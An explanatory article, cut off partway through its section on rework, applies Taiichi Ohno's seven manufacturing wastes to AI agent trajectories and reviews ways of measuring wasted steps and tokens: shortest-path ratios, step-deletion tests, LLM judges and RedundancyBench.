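# Measuring wasted effort in the work of AI agents

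## AI agents, trajectories and the seven wastes of manufacturing

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly calling tools and reading the results. People use agents to repair software, handle customer requests and look things up, and one task can take dozens of steps. Some of those steps contribute little, such as opening a file the agent has already read, running a search that finds nothing useful, or repeating a plan it wrote two steps earlier. Manufacturing engineers have had names for this kind of needless work for decades. Most come from Taiichi Ohno, the Toyota engineer who sorted it into seven wastes. Whether his categories can be used to measure an agent's work depends first on how an agent spends its effort.

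### How an agent works

A language model takes in and produces text in tokens, units of about a word or part of a word, and providers charge by the token. Everything else an agent does runs through the harness, the software around the model that supplies the tools, keeps the record and runs the loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes that loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model responds with either a final message, which ends the loop, or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format for the harness to do something, such as run a command. After a tool call, the harness carries out the request, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model.

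A step is one pass through the loop. The context is the text the model receives at a step. The trajectory is the ordered record of all the reasoning, messages, tool calls and tool results in the run.

Suppose a web shop's invoices are off by one cent whenever a discount applies, and the owner asks an agent to fix this. The instructions, tool descriptions and request take up 4,000 tokens. The example run below uses invented but plausible numbers, and "tokens added" counts both the model's output and the tool's.

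| Step | What the agent does | Tokens read | Tokens added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the project's files | 4,000 | 500 |
| 2 | Searches for the word "discount" | 4,500 | 700 |
| 3 | Reads the invoice file | 5,200 | 3,000 |
| 4 | Reads the customer-address file | 8,200 | 3,000 |
| 5 | Runs the tests and reproduces the fault | 11,200 | 1,000 |
| 6 | Edits the invoice file | 12,200 | 400 |
| 7 | Runs the tests; one still fails | 12,600 | 1,000 |
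| 8 | Edits the invoice file again | 13,600 | 400 |
| 9 | Runs the tests; all pass | 14,000 | 500 |
| 10 | Tells the owner what it changed | 14,500 | 200 |
| Total | | 100,000 | 10,700 |

### Why an early step costs more than its own tokens

The finished trajectory is 14,700 tokens long, but the model has read 100,000 tokens because at every step it reads everything that came before. Adding $a$ tokens at step $k$ of an $n$-step run adds $a(n-k)$ tokens of later reading. If every step adds $a$ tokens to a starting prompt of $c$ tokens, the total reading is $nc + a\,n(n-1)/2$ tokens, which grows with the square of the number of steps.

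Step 4 is the only step in the table that is irrelevant to the task, since customer addresses have nothing to do with rounding. The file added 3,000 tokens to the context, and the model read them at each of the six remaining steps, for a total of 18,000. The model also read 8,200 tokens of context to issue the call. Without step 4 the total falls to 73,800, so one step in ten accounts for more than a quarter of the reading. If the agent had opened the file just before its closing message, only that last step would have read it, adding 3,000 tokens instead of 18,000.

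Real trajectories show the same pattern on a larger scale. In *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction*, Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2025) collected runs in which a coding agent worked on real software faults. The average trajectory held 48,400 tokens in 40 steps, but the model read about a million tokens in total. It therefore read each token about twenty times on average, as one would expect if text arrived evenly over the 40 steps. Tool output made up 30,400 of the 48,400 tokens, much more than the model's own writing.

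Providers reduce this cost by caching the computation from the previous call and reusing it if the new prompt begins with exactly the same text. Bolin notes that computation then grows in proportion to the length of the conversation rather than to its square. Cached tokens are cheap individually, but agents read a great many of them. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) broke down the bills of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, over 500 coding tasks and found that cached re-reading was the largest expense in every phase.

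Caching also makes waste harder to remove later. If the harness deletes something from the middle of the record, the text after it no longer matches the cache and the provider has to process it again. Xiao and colleagues limited this reprocessing by having a second, cheaper model trim only recent steps, before much text followed them. Their method cut input tokens by 40 to 60 per cent and total cost by 21 to 36 per cent. The agent still solved about as many tasks, which suggests that a good part of the text agents carry forward is unnecessary.

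### What a success rate leaves out

Developers usually compare agents by the share of tasks they solve. One common benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real fault reports from open-source projects, each with tests that a correct repair must pass. By this measure, the invoice repair counts as one success with or without step 4, and would still count as one if the agent had taken sixty steps.

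Bai and colleagues ran eight models on that benchmark, four times per task. Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. The gap remained on the 230 tasks that all eight models solved, where success rates cannot distinguish the models.

Effort also varies when the same model repeats the same task. In the study, the most expensive of four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest on average. The often-quoted thirtyfold difference in tokens between two runs is the extreme. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that rerunning an identical task description produced a spread of a factor of 1.34, and none of the descriptions it tested changed that spread. Even the smaller figures mean that a single run is a poor guide to how much effort an agent normally needs.

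When Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs of each task by cost, success rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. This does not show that the additional tokens were wasted, since a run can become expensive because something has already gone wrong and the agent is trying to recover.

Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, therefore distinguish token cost, the whole bill, from token waste, the part that could be removed without losing useful work. They had a language model mark removable passages in the trajectories of six recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. About 18 per cent of the output tokens counted as waste. For more than 45 per cent of tasks, one agent's waste was longer than the entire output of another agent that solved the same task. These figures exclude the additional cost of re-reading the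 text the models wrote.

A token total does not show which part of a run was unnecessary, or why. That requires categories of waste, and the best-known set comes from car manufacturing.

### Ohno's seven wastes

Ohno (1912–1990) joined Toyota's motor company in 1943 as a shop-floor supervisor and rose to become an executive. Over those years he developed the Toyota Production System, a way of organising a factory so that parts arrive just when the next process needs them and work stops as soon as something goes wrong. In 1988 John Krafcik, an American engineer, gave the approach the name "lean", and the book *The Machine That Changed the World* (1990) made the name popular. The Japanese word for waste in this tradition is *muda*, and Ohno divided it into seven kinds:

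- Overproduction is making things before the next process or a customer needs them. A press stamps a thousand door panels on a day when the assembly line will fit two hundred.
- Waiting is idle time: a worker stands beside a machine until it finishes its cycle, or until a missing part turns up.
- Transport is needless movement of the product. Parts go to a warehouse and then on to a second machine that could have stood next to the first.
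- Overprocessing is work on a part beyond what the product requires, such as polishing a surface that the finished car will hide.
- Inventory is stock in excess of what the process needs to keep running, such as shelves of half-finished gearboxes.
- Motion is needless movement by the worker, who walks off to look for a wrench.
- Defects are faulty products and everything that follows from them. Someone drills the hinge holes off centre, and someone else has to take the door off and hang it again.

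*7 Wastes*, a glossary entry from the Lean Enterprise Institute, which teaches these methods, calls overproduction the worst of the seven because it contributes to the other six. A thousand surplus panels, for example, need shelves to hold them and carts and people to move them.

The list counts rework as a kind of defect rather than a separate waste. The Lean Enterprise Institute calls this category "correction" and includes inspection, rework and scrap in it. The grouping makes sense in a factory, where the bad hole comes first and makes the repair necessary. With an agent, a reader often notices the rework before the defect. The invoice trajectory plainly shows that the agent edited the same file twice, but only the failed test at step 7 reveals the mistake in the first edit. Rework is therefore easier to count than defects. Inspection fits poorly in this category if an agent's tests are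 what keep its mistakes from reaching the user.

The categories never had sharp borders. Thürer, Tomašević and Stevenson reviewed the literature in *On the Meaning of ‘Waste’* and found that neither Ohno nor Shigeo Shingo, the consultant who worked with him, defined waste itself. They listed its kinds and gave examples. Ohno's overprocessing, "taking unneeded steps to process the parts", overlaps with his category of motion. Shingo used "overprocessing" to mean making something that the customer does not value in the first place, and later writers added quality higher than necessary. Even the number seven may not be exact. A commenter on the blog of Baudin (2012) traces it to a Japanese saying that a person with no bad habits has at least seven, which Ohno supposedly adapted for managers who told him that their floor had no waste. The evidence for that story is thin, but it fits a list that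 people used to notice things as they walked round a factory, which takes less precision than measurement.

### Value-adding work and the two kinds of muda

The seven wastes rest on a simpler division of what workers do. Ohno, as Thürer and colleagues quote him, separated waste from work, and then divided work into a part that adds value and a part that does not. Value-adding work, such as welding, drilling or painting, changes the shape or character of the product. Later lean writers added that the customer must want the change. Reaching for a tool and clamping a part in place are necessary for welding but do not add value themselves.

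There are two types of *muda*. The Lean Enterprise Institute's *Waste* describes type one as activity that creates no value but is unavoidable with current technology and equipment, such as inspecting welds to make sure they are safe. A plainer name for type one is necessary non-value-adding work. Type two also creates no value, but a factory can get rid of it at once.

In the invoice task, only the two edits, steps 6 and 8, change the product. The owner does not want a search or a list of files, but the agent could not have found the fault without looking, so most of the remaining steps are type one. Step 4 looks like type two, at least to someone who already knows what the address file contains. Step 8 is harder to classify because it adds value by changing the code in the way the owner wanted, but it is also rework, needed only because step 6 had gone wrong.

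The share of value-adding steps is an unreliable measure of efficiency, because an agent could raise it simply by reading less code before it starts to edit, or by skipping its tests. Bai and colleagues divided the runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 into phases and found that 34 per cent of steps went to editing and debugging, 30 per cent to exploring the code, 17 per cent to testing and checking, and the rest to preparation and tidying up. By Ohno's definition, at most about a third of the steps added value. That share is not unusually low by lean standards, since the Lean Enterprise Institute holds that value-creating activities are a tiny fraction of the total in most businesses. A waste metric has to separate the two kinds of *muda*, which is much harder than identifying the edits.

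Thürer and colleagues distinguish "obvious" waste, which can be reduced without creating another form of waste, from "buffer" waste, which cannot. Spare stock is a buffer because without it, the next late delivery would stop the production line. By the same reasoning, an agent that skips a test saves a step but may let a defect through.

### From the factory to software, and from software to agents

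Mary Poppendieck worked in a video-cassette plant that adopted Toyota's methods in the early 1980s, under pressure from cheaper Japanese competitors. She had also worked as a programmer, and in 2003 she and Tom Poppendieck applied the seven wastes to software development. *Implementing Lean Software Development* (Poppendieck and Poppendieck, 2006) lists the software wastes as partially done work, extra features, relearning, handoffs, task switching, delays and defects. DZone, a website for programmers, prints this list in matching order beside Shingo's version of the factory list, and some pairs fit better than others. Unfinished code corresponds fairly well to stock on a shelf. Relearning, or finding out again what someone already knew, is paired with extra processing, although it resembles a worker hunting for a tool at least as much.

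The Poppendiecks themselves warned against taking the analogy too literally. Lean principles hold for software, they wrote, but the practices and measurements of factory operations usually do not suit development work. For example, engineers using one Toyota design method explore several solutions at once and discard most of them. The Poppendiecks credit this method with reaching better designs sooner, although it would look wasteful if judged by the number of discarded designs. Macomber and Howell, in *The Two Great Wastes in Organizations*, object more broadly to "force-fitting" Ohno's list to organisations and projects, where people coordinate, learn and innovate. The seven wastes do not address those activities. The objection applies to agents too, because much of an agent's run consists of finding out what the problem is.

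Several writers have nonetheless applied the list to AI. Meyer's *Waste at the Speed of AI* applies it to people who produce more than anyone needs with AI tools, and the consultancy Waracle applies the software version to programming teams that use generative AI. Both focus on the people using the tools. Neurometric's *Lean Inference Workflows*, a newsletter from a company with a commercial interest in the subject, comes closer to the agent. It announces seven wastes of running language models but lists only five, omitting transport and motion. The adaptations also differ. Waracle matches handoffs to motion, while DZone matches them to transport. Neurometric uses "overproduction" to mean using a large model where a small one would do, which Ohno would more likely have called overprocessing.

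Researchers who study trajectories have developed their own categories by reading agents' runs. Zeng and colleagues found four recurring patterns: restating what the context already contains, fetching the same information twice, padding, and detours, meaning exploration that was reasonable when the agent tried it but proved unnecessary. Restating and padding correspond to overprocessing, while repeated fetches and detours correspond to motion. Xiao and colleagues looked at the text an agent carries instead of its actions, and sorted the surplus into useless, redundant and expired information, all of which is inventory.

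The table below draws on both lines of work to translate the full list, using examples from the invoice task. Some events belong in two rows, so adding the rows together would count some of the waste twice. For example, opening the address file at step 4 was motion, and keeping its text until step 10 was inventory.

| Ohno's waste | Software counterpart | Possible form in an agent's run |
|---|---|---|
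| Overproduction | Extra features | The agent delivers more than the task called for, such as a currency converter alongside the rounding fix |
| Waiting | Delays | The agent stands idle while a slow test runs, or finished work sits in a queue until a person approves it |
| Transport | Handoffs | One agent summarises the invoice code for a second agent, which then opens the file anyway |
| Overprocessing | Relearning | The agent reasons or writes at greater length than the result needs, or restates its plan before every step |
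| Inventory | Partially done work | Text that no later step uses stays in the context, or half-made edits stay in the code |
| Motion | Task switching | The agent repeats a search, re-reads an unchanged file or follows a path that leads nowhere |
| Defects | Defects | The agent makes a faulty edit or a malformed tool call and then has to retry, repair or undo it; rework belongs here |

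## How to decide that a step was wasted

Anyone who knows where an invoice fault was can see that the agent didn't help itself by opening the customer-address file. But a metric needs a rule that leads everyone who applies it to the same verdict. Researchers have tried comparing a run with the shortest one that would have succeeded, deleting a step to see whether the task still succeeds, and marking text the agent could have left out. These methods often give different results for the same step, mostly because they rest on different assumptions about what the agent knew when it took the step.

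### Comparing the run with the shortest path

The comparison with a shortest path comes from robotics, where a working group wanted a single number for how well an agent finds its way through a building. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, recommended success weighted by path length, or SPL:

$$\text{SPL}=\text{average over all attempts of}\;\; s\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{d}{a}\right)$$

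For each attempt, $s$ is 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails, $d$ is the length of the shortest path to the goal, and $a$ is the length of the path the agent took. An agent scores 0.5 if it always reaches the goal by routes twice as long as necessary, or if it takes the shortest route half the time and fails the other half, so the score doesn't distinguish long routes from failures. The formula still has to include success, because otherwise an agent could score well by giving up early.

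With software agents, steps replace metres. Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025), in *OSWorld-Human*, worked out a minimal human route for each of the 369 tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate desktop programs. Two graduate students built the routes from forum answers and reference solutions, checked each other's work and carried out every route on the test machine. The resulting score averages human steps divided by agent steps, counts failed tasks as zero, and then applies a penalty for long failures:

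$$\text{WES}=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\,\frac{h_i}{p_i}\right)\left(1-\frac{\bar p_{\text{fail}}}{S}\right)$$

Here $r_i$ marks success, $h_i$ and $p_i$ are the human's and the agent's steps, $\bar p_{\text{fail}}$ is the average length of a failed run, and $S$ is the step limit. The best agent solved 41.4 per cent of the tasks but scored only 15.6 per cent.

Abhyankar and colleagues conclude that leading agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times more steps than necessary. Those multiples are the success rate divided by the score, under two ways of counting human steps. Because the score includes the penalty for failures, part of each multiple comes from tasks the agent never solved, so the multiples don't cleanly measure how much longer than necessary the successful runs were.

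*An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) avoids that problem by averaging the ratio of agent steps to human reference steps over solved tasks only. OpenAI's Operator had a ratio of 2.6, while other web agents had ratios of about 1.0. Operator explored websites widely to complete more tasks, whereas the others tended to commit to one approach and get stuck. An agent that solves only the straightforward tasks can therefore look very efficient on this measure. Agents that rarely fail can also take more steps than people. In *ComponentBench* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash passed 95.2 per cent of tasks in one setup but only 56.1 per cent within the human number of steps, even though one of its steps could bundle up to four actions.

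All of these ratios depend heavily on the reference path. Someone who already knew about the rounding fault could repair the invoice code with one edit and a message to the owner, which gives the ten-step run a ratio of 0.2. Adding a search, a look at the file and a test brings the reference to five steps and the ratio to 0.5. The choice between these references depends on whether finding the fault counts as part of the job. Anderson and colleagues faced the same problem, since an agent without a map can't know the shortest path through an unfamiliar building. They considered 0.5 a good score in that setting and suggested measuring people on the same routes for comparison.

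The ratio also depends on task length. One unnecessary step lowers it to 0.67 on a two-step task but only to 0.95 on a twenty-step task. For this reason, *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) warns against comparing SPL between sets of tasks with very different optimal lengths. For many tasks, nobody knows the optimal length. *Odysseys* (2026), a benchmark of long web tasks, uses no reference path and instead divides each task's score by the number of steps. The result can rank agents on the same tasks, but no value of it corresponds to zero waste. None of these ratios can identify which steps were wasted.

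### Deleting a step and keeping the rest

The removal test does identify individual steps, and it needs no reference path. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Redundant or Necessary?*, define it as follows. Let $Z(\tau)=1$ if trajectory $\tau$ completes the task and 0 if it does not, and let $\tau^{-t}$ be the same trajectory without step $t$ and with everything else unchanged. Then

$$\Delta_t(\tau)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } Z(\tau)=1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{-t})=1,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

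and step $t$ is redundant when $\Delta_t(\tau)=1$.

Deleting a necessary step while leaving everything else unchanged can make it look redundant. In the invoice run, step 7 was a test that failed. If someone deletes it, the second edit at step 8 is still in the record, so the code ends up the same and the task succeeds. By the formula, step 7 was redundant. But without that failure, the agent would have had no reason to make the second edit, and the owner would have received a faulty repair.

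The same argument applies to every step that only reads. Listing the files, searching, opening the invoice file and running the tests don't change the code, so deleting any of them cannot change the final result. Judging steps this way would leave only the edits, as if the agent had known from the start what to write.

Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TrajEvolve*, met this problem when they actually carried out the deletions. They worked mainly with ALFWorld, a household simulation in text, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. Both can replay a recorded list of actions exactly. Deleting one action can make later ones impossible, so the procedure removes those as well. If $D(t)$ is the set of later steps that can no longer run without step $t$, then step $t$ is redundant when

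$$Z\big(\tau\setminus(\{t\}\cup D(t))\big)=1.$$

In one run the agent had to put a clean knife on a side table. It went to two drawers and opened them, found no knife, and then saw one on the countertop. The agent could not open the first drawer without going to it, so removing the trip also removed the opening, and the replay still succeeded. The procedure labelled four of the ten steps redundant and kept the six that located, took, washed and delivered the knife.

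A replay takes little compute because it needs no language model, but Wen and colleagues use it only on actions that change the environment. They recognise that replay cannot show whether a step that only gathers information was needed, and they label all such steps necessary by default. The literal removal test labels them all redundant, so neither rule separates the useful ones from the useless ones.

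This matters little in ALFWorld, where most actions change something, but a great deal for coding agents. In the runs that Bai and colleagues analyzed, about two thirds of the steps were not editing or debugging.

Another option is to check whether later work used a step. *Giving Credit Where It's Due* (2026) does this for written reasoning by linking each step to the later steps that rely on it and passing credit backwards from the final answer. Under this method, a correct step is still redundant if nothing depends on it. The failed test at step 7 would keep its credit, since the edit at step 8 responds to it. The passing test at step 9 is harder to judge because no later edit uses it, but it is the agent's reason for stopping.

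### Deleting a step and running the agent again

A researcher can also delete something and let the agent continue from there, rather than hold the later steps fixed. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) does this with search agents. It removes one of the ten documents on a page of search results, keeps everything before that point identical, and attributes any change in what the agent does next to the missing document.

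A rerun's outcome can be safely attributed to deleting the step only if the agent would otherwise have done exactly the same thing again. Agents usually vary from run to run, and some of that variation determines whether they succeed. *ReplayRCA* (2026) cites a collection of failed runs in which retrying without any guidance repaired 6.90 per cent of the failures. Whether a single rerun without the deleted step succeeds or fails may therefore be due to chance.

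Evaluators can test whether a step was wasted by running the task many times with and without it and comparing success rates. For a single step, detecting a fall in success from 80 to 75 per cent takes about 1,100 runs of each version by the usual statistical standards (a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect).

When an agent is rerun without one of its steps, it can make up for the missing step. If someone deletes step 3, where the agent read the invoice file, the agent can open the file again. The success rate stays the same, so the step looks redundant, even though deleting it saved no effort. A rerun test therefore has to measure effort as well as success. A step was wasted if, without it, the agent succeeds as often and the whole run takes less effort.

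### Why single-step labels do not add up

Suppose an agent reads a refund policy twice and needs what it contains. Without the first reading it still has the second, and without the second it still has the first. Without either, it has to guess. If $a$ and $b$ are the two readings, a test that lets the agent react can give

$$\Delta_a=1,\qquad \Delta_b=1,\qquad\text{but}\qquad Z(\tau^{-\{a,b\}})=0.$$

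The same happens in a fixed replay when an agent issues the same command twice, for example to switch on a setting, since either command would have been enough. Hu and colleagues collect every step with $\Delta_t=1$ into a single set, which can contain more steps than the agent could have saved.

Deleting a single step can also make a wasted step look necessary. In an example from Wen and colleagues, an agent goes to a cabinet, opens it, goes to the bathroom, returns to the cabinet and takes out some clothes. Deleting only the return makes the task fail, because the agent is still in the bathroom when it tries to take out the clothes. The trip and the return were both unnecessary, but they have to be deleted together.

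A correct count would look for the shortest part of the run that still succeeds. If the run has $T$ steps, the number of wasted steps is

$$W(\tau)=T-\min\{|\sigma| : \sigma\subseteq\tau,\ Z(\sigma)=1\}.$$

A 40-step run has more than a trillion possible subsets of steps, too many to test. Wen and colleagues instead test the steps in order, starting with the first, and leave out each step they find redundant when they test later ones. This prevents double counting, but which steps are labeled redundant then depends on the order of testing. If the agent runs the same command twice, the procedure labels the first redundant and the second necessary. Most people would call the second one redundant, because the agent had already run the command.

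### Hindsight and foresight

That intuition about the second command depends on what the agent knew at the time, which none of the tests so far takes into account. In the knife task, for example, opening the two drawers turned out to be pointless, but the agent could not see inside them beforehand.

In *LAMB*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) use the same household simulation but classify such searches the opposite way. They call an action redundant if it reveals nothing new, makes no change that matters to the task and prepares no later step, judging only from information available before the action. Opening a drawer that the agent has already found empty is redundant, but exploring an unchecked place does not become so "merely because a more direct trajectory existed in retrospect".

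Some hindsight waste is unavoidable. If an object is equally likely to be in any of $n$ closed places and the agent must open them one at a time, it opens $(n-1)/2$ wrong ones on average. With five places, even an agent that searches perfectly wastes two openings on average. A hindsight score therefore depends partly on how much is hidden from the agent. Foresight is fairer for comparing agents, but a hindsight score is useful to someone who could give the agent a better map or an index of the files, because it estimates how many steps that information would save.

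Agents also waste a good deal by the more lenient standard. Ding and colleagues found that 16.4 per cent of their own agent's actions in ALFWorld were redundant, compared with 34.1 per cent for an earlier method called PABU. The untrained model they started from was more than 33 percentage points worse than their agent. In ScienceWorld, which simulates school science experiments, PABU had a lower rate than their agent, 4.66 per cent compared with 9.45 per cent. But PABU solved only 61.5 per cent of the tasks, while their agent solved 83.5 per cent, so a low rate of redundant actions does not by itself show that an agent is good.

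Foresight is harder to judge, because someone has to reconstruct what the agent could reasonably have expected. Opening the address file at step 4 was sensible if the search for "discount" at step 2 had returned that file. Otherwise, the agent had little reason to open it.

### RedundancyBench: can people and models label the steps?

Hu and colleagues built a benchmark, RedundancyBench, to test whether language models can recognise redundant steps. They ran Qwen-3.6-Plus on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service in retail, telecoms and air travel. Of the 278 trajectories, they kept the 200 that succeeded, which contain over 8,000 steps. Because the fixed tools in τ²-bench limit the kinds of redundancy that occur naturally, they also inserted artificial redundant steps.

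The labels cover four kinds of step: calls that fail by accident, such as through a network error; exact repeats with the same result; calls that are irrelevant or that the agent cannot yet make properly; and exploratory calls that do not contribute directly to the goal. If a customer wants to cancel flight FA-1003 and the agent also looks up FA-1002, the FA-1002 look-up is exploratory. The labels therefore include both hindsight waste and failures that the agent could not have prevented.

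Annotation took three rounds. First, a program flagged repeated calls, error messages and calls outside a reference list of correct actions. Six experts then corrected the flags. Finally, they checked samples of each other's work and revised the guidelines where they disagreed. Annotating one trajectory took about an hour. The procedure never tests whether deleting a step changes the outcome, so the labels reflect the experts' reading of the guidelines rather than the formula that defines redundancy. This avoids the formula's absurd result of classifying useful reads as redundant, but a model could apply the formula perfectly and still score badly.

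The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro as LLM judges, that is, as models that label another model's trajectory. The judge received a step on its own, the step with three neighbours on either side, or the whole trajectory. The step-level score is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged steps that really are redundant) with recall (the share of redundant steps that the judge flags):

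$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

The best overall score that Hu and colleagues report is 24.88 per cent, from DeepSeek-V4-Pro with neighbouring steps. They report 16.69 per cent for GPT-5.4 with whole trajectories, but they seem to have averaged it differently. The DeepSeek figure is the plain mean of its scores in the three domains, and the same calculation gives GPT-5.4 28.8 per cent. The scores are low under either calculation and vary widely by domain, with GPT-5.4 reaching 57.31 per cent in telecoms and 8.03 per cent in retail. Judges did better at deciding whether a trajectory contained any redundancy, and GPT-5.4 was right 70.88 per cent of the time.

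The judge was instructed to mark suspicious steps as redundant, which encourages false alarms and may explain part of the difficulty. The models are also older than those agents run on now, so the scores are better evidence of how difficult the labels are than of the limits of current judges.

In another experiment on the airline tasks, GPT-4o also received the reference list of correct actions. Its step-level score rose from 9.72 to 22.92 per cent for single steps, from 18.67 to 20.92 with neighbouring steps, and from 12.54 to 24.37 with the whole trajectory. Some improvement was likely, since the first round of annotation had used the same list to flag steps. GPT-4o's low scores even with the list are more surprising. A reference list records the required actions, but an agent may need several look-ups that are not on it before it can act.

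### Marking removable text

A necessary step can contain unnecessary text, such as three paragraphs of repeated planning before a one-line edit. Zeng and colleagues therefore mark passages instead of whole steps. If $T$ is the number of output tokens and $T_{\text{kept}}$ the number left once everything removable without loss of useful work is gone, the waste share is

$$w=\frac{T-T_{\text{kept}}}{T}.$$

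An LLM judge reads the complete trajectory and sorts the removable passages into four patterns that Zeng and colleagues found by reading runs. The patterns are restate (e.g. quoting a policy from the instructions), duplicate-fetch (repeating a call whose result has not changed), padding (e.g. a long expression of sympathy in a customer-service reply) and detour.

Zeng and colleagues call the first three strict waste, which an agent could avoid at the time. They keep detours separate, so the measure distinguishes waste an agent could have foreseen from waste that is clear only in hindsight.

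The judge's instructions cover several borderline cases. Rereading an unchanged file is a duplicate, but rerunning a test after an edit is not, because the earlier result no longer holds. Copying out the rule that basic-economy tickets are not refundable is restating, but concluding that this particular booking is basic economy, and so not refundable, is useful work. The judge is not told whether the run succeeded. It has to quote each passage word for word so that a program can find the passage and count its tokens.

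The table below applies fixed replay, the judge's rules and a foresight standard to steps from the invoice run, plus one invented repeat.

| Step | Fixed replay | The judge's rules | Foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the address file (step 4) | Redundant | Detour | Depends on what the search had returned |
| Runs a test that fails (step 7) | Redundant | Necessary, since the code had changed | Not wasted |
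| Runs tests that pass (step 9) | Redundant | Necessary, for the same reason | Not wasted if the second edit could have been wrong |
| Reads the unchanged invoice file again | Redundant | Duplicate-fetch | Wasted if the text is still in the context |

Counting output tokens has its own drawback, which is that it leaves out what the agent reads. The request to open the address file might take the agent fifty tokens to write, and only those fifty count towards the waste share, not the 3,000 tokens that came back or the 18,000 tokens of later reading they caused. The measure is therefore much more sensitive to wordy agents than to agents that open too many files.

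### How Zeng and colleagues checked their labels

Zeng and colleagues tested whether agents could manage without the marked text, which the annotators of RedundancyBench did not do. They chose Kimi-K3 because its full reasoning is visible, and used it on the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified and on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of general tool use.

In the first experiment they stopped a run partway, deleted the strict waste so far and let the agent continue.

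| Benchmark and point of deletion | Share of the model's text deleted | Solved before | Solved after | Tasks worse / better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 25% of the way | 19.8% | 81.7% | 81.7% | 3 / 3 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 50% | 14.2% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 1 / 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 75% | 15.9% | 91.3% | 91.3% | 0 / 0 |
| MCP-Atlas, after turn 1 | 47.5% | 75.3% | 65.6% | 9 / 0 |
| MCP-Atlas, after turn 2 | 40.8% | 74.2% | 74.2% | 2 / 2 |
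| MCP-Atlas, after turn 3 | 32.0% | 71.8% | 73.2% | 0 / 1 |

Five of the six rows show practically no effect. The exception is the deletion after the first turn on MCP-Atlas, where nine tasks went from solved to unsolved and none went the other way. If the deletion made no difference, nine changes in the same direction would occur only about once in 250 experiments, so the drop is probably not due to chance.

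The median deletion in the first turn was only 111 tokens. One possible explanation is that restating the request at the start helps an agent decide what to do, even though every fact in the restatement is already in the context. The judge's rules count such a restatement as waste. A deletion can also do the most harm in the first turn. Three quarters of the way through a software repair, the agent may have done most of the work, so a harmless deletion at that point is weaker evidence that the step was wasted.

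The second experiment looked for smaller effects. The researchers deleted marked passages from earlier reasoning and sampled the agent's next action sixteen times, then did the same with the original context. They measured the distance between two actions by how few tokens they shared, and compared the two groups with the energy distance

$$\mathcal{E}=2\,\bar d_{AB}-\bar d_{AA}-\bar d_{BB}.$$

$\bar d_{AB}$ is the average distance between an action from one group and an action from the other, while $\bar d_{AA}$ and $\bar d_{BB}$ are the average distances within each group. The result is large when the deletion changes the agent's behaviour more than it ordinarily varies. Reshuffling the 32 actions 2,000 times showed how large the result could be by chance.

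Deleting the marked text shifted the next action significantly in 3.0 per cent of turns on SWE-bench Verified and 10.5 per cent on MCP-Atlas. Deleting all earlier reasoning did so in 25.0 and 37.9 per cent of turns, respectively. Chance alone would produce about 5 per cent at the significance threshold used, so the SWE-bench figure is no higher than chance. Pooling all SWE-bench turns did reveal an effect, but it was only 1.8 per cent of the agent's natural variation. The MCP-Atlas figure is about twice the chance level, which is consistent with the problem with first-turn deletions.

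In the last experiment, a judge removed restatements and padding from each piece of reasoning while the agent worked, and the model then regenerated its reply and tool call from what was left. On SWE-bench Verified, this cut 41 per cent of the reasoning, and the share of tasks solved rose from 89.0 to 89.5 per cent. On MCP-Atlas, it cut 46 per cent, and the share fell from 65.0 to 62.3 per cent. Removing all the reasoning lowered the shares to 73.0 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and 56.0 per cent on MCP-Atlas.

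These results are good evidence that agents do not need to keep most of the marked text, but weaker evidence that they did not need to write it. The judge pruned the reasoning after the model had written all of it, so any conclusion that survived may have depended on earlier sentences that the judge removed. Similarly, deleting the failed test in step 7 looks harmless because the repair it led to is still there. A stricter experiment would prevent the model from writing the restatements and check whether it reached the same conclusions.

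### How much of the output is waste

Zeng and colleagues count roughly 18 per cent of output tokens as waste, and detours are the largest component for almost all of the six models. The deletion experiments covered only strict waste, and only for Kimi-K3, so the estimate for detours rests only on the judge's reading of each run in hindsight.

The share of waste varied much more between benchmarks than between models. It was generally highest on MCP-Atlas, where agents have to search through many unfamiliar tools, as one would expect if much of the waste is unavoidable searching. Longer contexts did not consistently contain a larger share of waste. Failed runs generally had more wasteful replies and tool calls than successful runs, but Kimi-K3's reasoning was more wasteful in successful runs.

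The estimate can also miss waste, because the judge tends to accept each retry as reasonable when an agent keeps pursuing something impossible.

Other ways of counting give very different totals. In *CARE-PO* (2026), a judge found that 61.0 per cent of a small search agent's tool calls could be removed, and 68.0 per cent in a separate set of 221 trajectories. These are shares of tool calls rather than tokens and come from a much weaker model, so they do not contradict the 18 per cent figure.

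## Rework: failed, repeated and undone steps

The 18 per cent that Zeng and colleagues count as waste leaves out most rework. When an agent corrects its own faulty edit, a judge looking for removable text keeps the correction because the task would fail without it. But the agent could have avoided that effort by making the edit correctly the first time.

Rework is effort an agent spends redoing or undoing its earlier work because that work was defective. In a trajectory, it usually appears as a retry after a failed tool call, an edit the agent later reverts, or a repeated attempt to fix the same fault.

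### Rework share and first-pass yield

The simplest measure is the rework share, which can use steps, tokens or money as its unit:

$$\text{rework share}=\frac{\text{effort spent on rework}}{\text{total effort in the run}}$$

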